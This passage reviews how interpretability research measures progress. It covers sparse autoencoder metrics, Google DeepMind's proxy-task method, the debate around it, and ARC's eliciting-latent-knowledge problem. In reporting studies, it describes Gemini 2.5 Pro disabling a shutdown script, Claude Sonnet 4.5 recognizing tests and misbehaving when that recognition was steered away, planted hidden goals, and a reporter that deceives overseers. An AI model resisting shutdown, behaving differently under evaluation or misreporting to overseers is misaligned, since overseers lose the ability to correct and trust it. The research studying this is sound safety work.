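Much of that figure comes from the baseline. Erasing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If erasing them had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 82.5%. A rise of 0.35 is also not small, since the model typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability.

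OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem with GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and scored 98.2%. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The researchers preferred the compute figure, which uses the same kind of conversion as Greenblatt's criterion.

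An auditor could not tell from either figure whether the features expose a hidden goal. Suppose a model has learned a goal that affects one token in 10,000, and the autoencoder in the example misses it completely, which adds 5.0 to the loss on those tokens. Averaged over all the text, the loss rises by 0.0005, and loss recovered drops from 95% to 94.993%. An auditor who searches the features for the goal will find nothing, and could not have predicted this from the score. Another autoencoder might score 80% because it handles punctuation badly and still have a clear feature for the goal. Even with a score of 100%, an auditor might not find the goal, because it could be spread over hundreds of features that nobody can interpret.

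### Competing on the trade-off

Bricken and colleagues had given an early and fairly specific account of what a good set of features would need. People should be able to say when each feature is active, its effects on later layers should fit that description, and the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. With such features, researchers could monitor a network for a particular feature or change its behavior predictably. But loss could measure only the third condition. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent quite some time looking for a single number to guide their work and had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

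Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up sparse autoencoders because they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation, which would make many other tasks in the field easier. Its two main goals in a 2024 progress update were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Neither goal specifies a result that would count against the method.

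The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity was much easier to work on. Researchers can plot the best fidelity a design achieves at each level of L0. If a new design has a better curve everywhere, they can call it an improvement without deciding how much fidelity is enough.

In April 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) separated deciding whether a feature is present from estimating its strength, and applied the penalty only to the decision. This removed shrinkage, and the new autoencoders needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. In June, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest values for each token, a design called TopK. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al.) gave every feature its own threshold and set values below it to zero. This design, JumpReLU, beat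 Gated autoencoders at every sparsity level and matched or slightly beat TopK.

These researchers knew the limits of their scores. The Gated paper warns that the two metrics do not give the full picture, and it reports a small double-blind study in which people judged the new features about as interpretable as the old ones. Gao and colleagues wrote that the real aim was to find features useful for applications, and that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly yet have no interesting structure. They also used 61 datasets to check whether single features matched known concepts such as sentiment and language.

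Such checks could show that a better curve had not made the features harder to read. They did not compare the autoencoder with the best alternative method for a task that somebody needed done. The hope for "an interpretable representation of any activation" was sincere, but it was compatible with every improvement in the curve, so stating it was a ritual that did not help anyone choose a metric.

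### Testing the tool on a job

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. A reconstruction score tests neither. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar standard in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) by asking whether its investment had been worthwhile. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

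The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, which they could describe without mentioning interpretability. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's activations at one layer. They compared it with a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few autoencoder features. They predicted that the sparse probe would do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

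The 4,046 training examples were a mix of harmful requests and harmless instructions. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The 3,850 examples in the main test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capital letters.

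The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 1.0 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on new examples of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra training on chat data improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap.

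Average fidelity is a poor guide here because the autoencoder discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar data but did matter for unfamiliar data. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar data.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of their features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions. Fixing such flaws also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them. The team also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues wrote that the result alone would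 not have changed their priorities, but it fitted with what others were finding.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under harder conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative. They concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

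Results on other tasks were also mostly discouraging. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings by Farrell and others on unlearning, but see some promise in it for image generators. For steering, which means pushing a model's behavior in a chosen direction, Wu and others found that prompting worked better than autoencoder features. Nguyen and others did find autoencoders better for detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the text was in English.

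Autoencoders did better when researchers did not already know what they were looking for. Someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it to train a probe, whereas an autoencoder produces candidate features without either. Researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to be active only when a model recognized the person or thing it was asked about. Changing these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying it did not know, or refuse to answer a simple question.

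In another experiment, by Marks and others, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Autoencoders helped. The experiment measures what an auditor wants to know much more directly than loss recovered does, but it was easier than a real audit because the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. Google DeepMind's team thought highly of the work but doubted that the same approach would necessarily succeed on a model that had acquired a goal by accident.

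### Google DeepMind's judgement and the case for the defense

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team said it had made significant tactical errors and progressed much more slowly than it could have with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that track progress toward a more distant goal. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and the team did not know how to interpret anything less: "And what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" An improvement in the score did not show what autoencoders could do.

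By this account, the team learned little about its original question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023). Nanda, in his talk, puts this period in the first half of 2024. Later tests led the team to move most of its effort elsewhere, because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. The team now starts projects from a goal and a test task. Google DeepMind also notes that when Anthropic's researchers later tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently under evaluation, sparse autoencoders did not beat a much simpler steering method.

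The team's judgement that proxy tasks would have been faster is plausible, but it can't be tested, and the team made it while recommending proxy tasks to others. The Gated paper already included autoencoders for a model with 7 billion parameters, which was probably large enough for a probing test. But researchers could easily have blamed a failure at that stage on shrinkage or some other fault in an immature tool. The 2025 results were more convincing partly because researchers had spent a year fixing such faults.

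That is one reason to think better reconstruction was worth pursuing. The JumpReLU paper argued that autoencoders must be faithful to be useful for practical tasks, and the probing study gives this some support. If the reconstruction has lost the information that a probe needs, no choice of features can recover it.

Researchers also had to show that the method worked at scale, because the 2023 study that raised hopes had examined a model with a single layer. In larger autoencoders, many features stop activating during training and become useless. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures, and cut this to 7% in their autoencoder with 16 million features. Without such work, nobody could have used the method to search a model like GPT-4. Google DeepMind agrees that the field met this basic requirement.

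These arguments justify improving reconstruction until it is good enough for some use. They would have been a better guide in 2024 if someone had named that use and tested whether the autoencoders were good enough for it. Google DeepMind later asked how much error is acceptable, which suggests that its team had not done this.

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, still defends internal measures of progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Gao argues that the field still has much room to improve on them, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones. For one of the measures he favors, researchers write an explanation of when each feature activates, use it to predict the feature's values, and put those predictions into the model. If the model still performs well, the explanations must have captured most of what matters. This test is much stricter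 than loss recovered, which checks the autoencoder's numbers but not the explanations of what they mean.

A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a person cannot hold all the detail an AI contains. Google DeepMind's team objects instead that even ambitious work should be shown to be useful on tasks. Gao, however, expects understanding to be most useful for future systems, which may differ greatly from the models available for testing today.

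### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Work on the method has continued. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of interpretability tools for its open models, in December 2025. But several 2026 studies have examined whether any of the usual scores can identify a good autoencoder.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A hidden goal that affects one token in 10,000 would be among the rare features.

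The same researchers then trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while restricting some of the autoencoders' parts to random values. If the standard scores detect meaningful features, these autoencoders should have scored far worse than fully trained ones.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
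| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling one of the handicapped versions "random" is a slight overstatement, because it could adjust its feature directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, so this version could learn a good deal. The comparison still counts against the scores, because they barely distinguish an autoencoder that was free to learn from one whose learning was restricted.

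Features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that runs with different random starting values shared only about 30% of their features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained on a tenth of the usual data scored almost the same on a set of standard tests. In one comparison, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.805 to 0.797. Such similar behavior does not guarantee that the features are reproducible, a point made in the paper's subtitle.

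Testing autoencoders on practical tasks instead of reconstruction has not solved the measurement problem either. SAEBench, the standard test suite for autoencoders, includes several tasks meant to reflect real uses. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures, partly with *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Two of the six failed basic checks. One is supposed to measure whether removing certain features disrupts a single concept without affecting related ones, but at some settings its scores fell as the autoencoders were trained longer. The other is supposed to measure whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, but it ranked an autoencoder with perfect features below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

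The most reliable task was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it separated similar designs poorly. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, with three training runs each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Plain reconstruction error separated autoencoders more cleanly than any other score, which helps explain why researchers had found it such an attractive target.

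## DeepMind's rule that a project starts from a goal and a test task

In December 2025, after spending much of a year on reconstruction scores, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a procedure for choosing what to measure. It appeared in the same post that explained the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. A project should start from a theory of impact, which researchers use to pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring people closer to being ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Next, they choose a proxy task that tracks progress toward the North Star. They look for a method only after choosing the task, and they try the simplest methods first.

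In his talk, Nanda said that researchers easily fool themselves and that an objective task helps them find out whether an insight is true. He said the task also has to track a goal that matters, because a true insight can still be useless.

One theory of impact can lead to several North Stars. Google DeepMind gives the example of a team that wants to catch an AI scheming against its developers. If the team aims to identify hidden goals, the task might be a blind search for a goal planted in a model, like the one Marks and others ran. The team could instead aim to detect deception, and its task might be to spot lies that models tell in ordinary use, for instance about having faked a test. Google DeepMind has doubts about the lie-detection task because researchers would first have to establish that the examples involve deception. It thinks a team could reasonably put off studying lie detection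 until someone finds better examples.

### How to tell whether a task is a good proxy

The main check is whether succeeding at the task would make the researchers more confident that they had made progress on the North Star. If not, they need a different task. Google DeepMind's example of a bad proxy is a benchmark on which a lie detector can succeed by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". A text search for that phrase could get a perfect score, and nobody would conclude that strategic deception had become detectable. The researchers can reject this benchmark before anyone builds a detector.

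This check depends on the team's own judgement, and a team that is easily convinced can approve almost any task. It would be stricter if the researchers also had to write down how large a result would convince them. The procedure requires a test task but no such criterion for progress.

Even a good proxy can become a poor measure once researchers optimize for it (Goodhart's law), so they should keep asking how it could diverge from what they care about and what would happen on different data. If the task stops tracking the North Star, they should adjust or replace it. Making this correction possible is one of the main reasons to have a North Star. Google DeepMind rejects reducing reconstruction error as a proxy task because it sees no clear North Star behind that task.

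People can disagree about which test tasks will keep tracking the goal. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by forcing it to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". A commenter under the post expected this trick to fail on smarter models that know to look out for it, and suggested testing it on a model trained to know about it. The reply was that a good proxy in a real model is better when one exists, because artificial models may have quirks of their own. Both sides accepted that the trick's success rate on current models is not the goal.

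When the best available task is very poor, the team usually advises waiting. This advice rules out whole projects, which most statements of purpose don't do. For example, the team considers detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words extremely important, but it is so unsure what such models will look like that it finds the problem hard to study productively.

The preference for simple methods applies even when researchers chose a problem because they expected it to need complicated ones. In one case, the team wanted to know whether apparently misaligned behavior had a harmless explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that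 it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations. Palisade researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

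The post opens with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented situations where it could gain from acting unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of them, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test.

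In Google DeepMind's work on test recognition, the theory of impact is that people need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. For the proxy task, researchers choose a behavior in a current model that depends on the model recognizing a test, and try to suppress that recognition.

The interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey and his team at Anthropic did this with *steering*. They recorded the model's activations for two short prompts, one saying that the assistant was being tested and the other that it was talking with a user. Subtracting one set from the other gives a steering vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents the idea of being tested. The researchers then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction while it worked through the 100 situations. They tried 14 vectors, four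 from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features.

All 14 vectors reduced the remarks about testing, and some also made the model misbehave. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, while most vectors produced rates between 1% and 5% or no misaligned actions. The "roughly 8%" in Google DeepMind's account is therefore the largest effect of 14 attempts. It shows that the perfect score depended partly on recognizing the tests, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

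Results on two other tests were weaker.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | About 11% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | Over 40% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | Not reported | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind concluded that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's own conclusion was milder and fits the table better. Anthropic concluded that the good behavior depends partly on recognizing a test, and that the model also improved for other reasons. On the sabotage test, suppressing recognition closed only a small part of the gap between the two models. Either Sonnet 4.5 really behaves better there, or the vectors stopped it from mentioning the test without fully removing its suspicion.

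The case also shows that choosing a metric can be hard even with a clear North Star. The researchers could not simply look for the vector that caused the most misbehavior, because it might just make the model worse. Lindsey thinks it would be bad to optimize for misbehavior at all. He would optimize for how well the steering suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested, so that the resulting rate of misbehavior remains a valid measurement. But several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests and still did not lead to blackmail, one of the misbehaviors the researchers were looking for, so a low rate of such remarks is not enough to identify a good vector. Anthropic also could not rule out that a vector mixed the idea of being tested with something related to ethics, although its prompts did not mention good or bad behavior.

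Lindsey told Google DeepMind that this Anthropic experiment began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The team wasn't following the procedure, so the North Star and proxy task can't have influenced its choice of metric, though they describe the project well.

### A cue that nobody can remove from the data

A better example of choosing the target first is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which Google DeepMind's team supervised in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The theory of impact was that developers should be able to control directly what a model learns from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a purpose. Training data sometimes contain a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't what makes it right. Developers can often fix the data, but sometimes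 they realistically cannot, for example when a very capable model detects hints that it is in a training environment.

The North Star was to control fine-tuning in those cases. The proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained the cue and, without changing the data, prevent the model from learning the cue.

Suppose a company wants a model to choose the more accurate of two answers, and in all 1,000 training pairs the accurate answer is also the longer one. A model that has learned to choose long answers gets the same perfect training score as one that has learned to judge accuracy. New pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one would distinguish the two models, because the first would get all of those pairs wrong. If 50 of the training pairs had been of this kind, the company could have given them extra weight. The proxy task rules out this remedy, along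 with deleting the cue or collecting better examples. An engineer would try these remedies first, so the statement clearly constrained the work.

Casademunt and Juang changed the dataset but kept the same theory of impact and basic task throughout. They tried several methods that failed, including one that blocked changes to the model in the direction of unwanted concepts. The method that worked removes the directions that represent those concepts from the model's activations. It can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

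Google DeepMind calls its account of this project "stylised", and the supervisors wrote it after the project had succeeded. The account leaves out why the researchers changed the dataset. Replacing an early dataset was harmless if it didn't contain a cue that the model would learn. But if the researchers switched because their methods kept failing, readers would need to know about the abandoned datasets to judge how widely the final method works.

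### Two weeks of exploration and a target found afterwards

Google DeepMind makes an exception for exploratory projects, where researchers follow their curiosity. They should start in a setting that is likely to be useful for several reasons, such as models that reason at length or real cases of worrying behavior. Small models like GPT-2 and models with artificially trained-in quirks do not qualify, so projects on those need a more convincing North Star and proxy task. The researchers explore freely within a set time limit, then look for a proxy task to confirm their findings. If they cannot find one, they should usually drop the project.

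The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It recommends stepping back every few days to ask what the main idea is, and talking to someone outside the project when time is up. Researchers who have no proxy task by then may extend the limit once, to another fixed date. Elsewhere in the post, the team is less strict and says people can treat the limit as a point to decide consciously whether to continue. It would allow more time for research with slower experiments, such as designing new architectures.

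Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin began one project this way, asking what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model, token by token. The predictions were mostly similar but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack, but not at the right points. To test this, they let the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

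Recovering that performance with as little help as possible became the project's proxy task only after the earlier experiments, so it could not influence them or stop the researchers from choosing a convenient metric for them. It could still limit their conclusions, because they would have had to give up their explanation if the combined model had performed no better than the base model.

A task found afterwards is much less useful if the researchers choose it because they already know that it works. Google DeepMind discusses this problem for the name-recognition features that can make a model invent an answer. Many steering vectors could interfere with the phrase "I don't know", so the effect alone is weak evidence. The team found it convincing because they had found the features through a search that made no reference to refusing to answer. Such evidence requires a record of how the researchers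 found the feature, and ideally of the other tasks they tried.

The team also requires the final check to make sense outside interpretability. A feature whose typical examples look like evaluation awareness is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation changes how often a model resorts to blackmail. This rule excludes many of the measures discussed for sparse autoencoders, even when the researchers choose the task last.

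The time limit is also set in advance, but it constrains how long people work on an idea, not how they measure it. Lindsey's team would probably have exceeded it. In a project led by Christina Lu, the researchers started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a crisp goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's persona. They could then ask whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable, a question they couldn't have asked earlier. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

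Google DeepMind admires this work and thinks the project might have failed if it had used proxy tasks from the start. But it argues that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement about what to pursue and is often among the first to examine a new frontier model, where interesting findings are likely. Most researchers have neither advantage. This explanation is reasonable, but both sides are reasoning from projects that succeeded. Someone would also have to count the explorations that found nothing useful to know whether the two-week limit does more good than harm.

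As a compromise, the team chooses a tentative proxy task, pursues it for a few days, and may then replace it. The team searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behavior and signs of evaluation awareness, and found both, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The team says it was much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

### Breakthroughs that nobody could have justified in advance

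Richard Ngo rejects justifying research by its expected uses. In his 2023 reply to Segerie, he asked readers to imagine describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He thought alignment researchers reason backward too much from the results they want. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, since people still have to decide which directions are promising by examining the particular difficulties of each. Ngo replied that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback.

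Ngo went further in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that talking about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that pays off in ten years itself steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the biggest breakthroughs beforehand. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and it would only have made things worse if they had restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years.

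Google DeepMind assumes that its work should be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and it describes basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark". It thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers who can check each step get more done for the same effort.

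The team concedes to Ngo that undirected exploration might well produce the most important insights and that time limits might prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much of this work to do, but agree that some of the field should do it. They argue only that an additional researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven science already attracts more people than its value warrants. They find it hard to tell how crowded the more specific goal of complete reverse-engineering is.

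The answer therefore depends on how often undirected work succeeds. Suppose one undirected project in 200 leads to a breakthrough worth 500 ordinary results. On average, an undirected project is then worth 2.5 times as much as one that reliably produces a single ordinary result. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, an undirected project is worth half as much as the reliable one. We can't estimate the success rate from the examples of Newton and Darwin, because people forget the projects that led nowhere.

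In the later discussion, Rohin Shah argued that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo worries that engineering without a deep understanding of intelligence helps only if people get lucky, and may do harm, but he clarified that he does not think everyone will die unless people gain that understanding first. He also worried that the purpose of a practical goal can change. Stopping models from acting differently when tested could be part of fixing misalignment, but it could also turn into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could serve either purpose, which shows that a North Star does not determine how people will use the result. Another commenter challenged Ngo's position by pointing out that open-ended curiosity was also a main driver of the AI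 progress that created these risks.

The interpretability researcher David Bau argued for curiosity in a workshop talk the same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts how Venetian glassmakers were already producing useful spectacles when Galileo learned of the Dutch spyglass in 1609. He improved it and showed Venice's senators ships 50 miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

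A reader objected to the idea that Galileo acted on idle curiosity, saying that he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added context to a paragraph about Galileo's interest in Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo therefore had a target question, and observations that could bear on it, without having a theory of impact. Google DeepMind would largely accept such a project. It says that North Stars and theories of change are probably less relevant to people whose goal is scientific understanding, but that these people should still test their insights with objective tasks.

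### Understanding and the number that stands in for it

Bau wants researchers to ask what thinking and meaning are even if there is no practical reason to answer. Other defenders of ambitious interpretability want understanding because they expect to need it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao says the pragmatic approach is like debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's inner state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects a safety method to last longer, or at least give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

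Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, and thinks his field already has it. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of over two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes one kind of sentence. Each head has 64 channels, which makes more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. Still, it measures progress without a safety task. Google DeepMind would want to know what people can do with the simpler circuits.

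Yogesh, a critic of the pragmatic approach, expects this demand to squeeze out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), Yogesh argued that researchers are trying to keep two scoreboards, one for whether they have learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they have improved a chosen metric, such as the rate of deception. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive, but on the second scoreboard it competes with black-box methods, which are faster and cheaper because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In Yogesh's account, only research that beats those methods survives, and people eventually count improvement in the metric as the only form of progress and stop asking whether they have understood anything.

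Google DeepMind had partly answered this in its December post. A proxy task can be about understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or using an explanation to predict what a change to the prompt will do. The team also thinks comparisons with simpler methods matter less when the contribution is an insight. Venhoff and Arcuschin did not have to show that their method was the best way to compare two models.

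But the team also believes that work on today's models contributes to safety mostly through methods, because those models differ too much from future ones for most insights to be directly useful. It values the work on recognized names mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration, and less for what that work revealed about false answers. The team considers it crucial to compare a new method with simpler ones, so on its view most projects of this kind would face the test that worries Yogesh. Whether that is a loss depends on how well insights from today's models carry over to later ones, and Gao is more optimistic about this than the team is.

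Yogesh's main example is less convincing. In May 2026, Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Its researchers warned that the translator might describe things the activations do not contain. Yogesh takes this to mean the method may fail on both scoreboards. But a suitable proxy task could expose a false description. If the text describes a model as suspecting it is being tested, researchers can suppress the suspicion and see whether the model's behavior changes.

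*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both visions from December 2025, proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning something important about another model's internals. In one version, the assistant predicts a model's behavior from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list, so people can inspect what the answers are based on. The proxy task would then be a training objective, and training would constantly push the assistant to exploit any flaw in it. The researchers would therefore have to be much surer of their proxy than a team that uses one for an occasional check.

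### What the team kept and changed in 2026

People were already using this approach when the team described it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on it. The rule still allowed the team to use sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind published *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) less than three weeks after the post.

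The team's later work shows its preference for simple methods. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that extremely simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behavior between two models. Earlier work mostly compared models on a fixed set of prompts, which may miss rare differences. The agents instead write their own prompts and follow up on what they find.

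*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), by other researchers, compares a simple method based on an ordinary language model with one based on sparse autoencoders on the same kind of problem. It first sets out what a good method should achieve, then turns those requirements into an evaluation. The two methods did about equally well overall but had different strengths, which a single overall score would have hidden. The result supports trying the simple method first, but not discarding the other one.

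Another project changed the team's view of where to look for problems. One of its tentative North Stars in December had been to find out whether models learn to recognize tests during reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward good results. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from earlier stages, namely pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. The team had expected otherwise and said the finding would inform its future safety work, but warned that it may not apply to other models or to later versions of Gemini. A task that looks only at reinforcement learning would now be a poor proxy for finding out where most of these properties come from.

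Given this finding, the obvious remedy was to remove examples of undesirable behavior from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly and discusses seven possible reasons. The team studied three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. If the team's goal had been only to identify which training stage a trait came from, it could have stopped after the first finding. Trying to remove the traits showed that knowing the stage was not enough to fix them.

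## The Alignment Research Center's written path from its goal to its test problems

Google DeepMind's team wants frequent feedback from tasks on today's models. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization that works mostly on theory, worry that a method that succeeds on such tasks could fail soon after AI systems become smarter than people. They start with a problem they expect future systems to pose and work from it, in writing, to mathematical problems they can attempt now.

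### What a model knows and its overseers cannot check

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they like. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out what would really happen.

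The target question is how to train the system to report what it knows in such cases, a problem ARC calls *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The theory of impact is that if people can ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer, they can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

An obvious metric is accuracy on questions that people can answer. Developers could add a second output to the model, a "reporter", train it on easy cases and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. The *direct translator* puts the model's own knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so both score 100% on this metric. They differ only where people are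 wrong, and developers have no correct answers for scoring those cases.

The target question therefore rules out the easiest metric. High accuracy on checkable questions is no evidence of progress unless something else favors the direct translator. (Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which trains strong models on weaker supervisors' answers, does rely on a score of this kind.)

### One plausible counterexample is enough

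ARC replaced the score with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible situation defeats the method, even if it is unlikely. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong, so borderline cases don't count.

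The first round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, as above.
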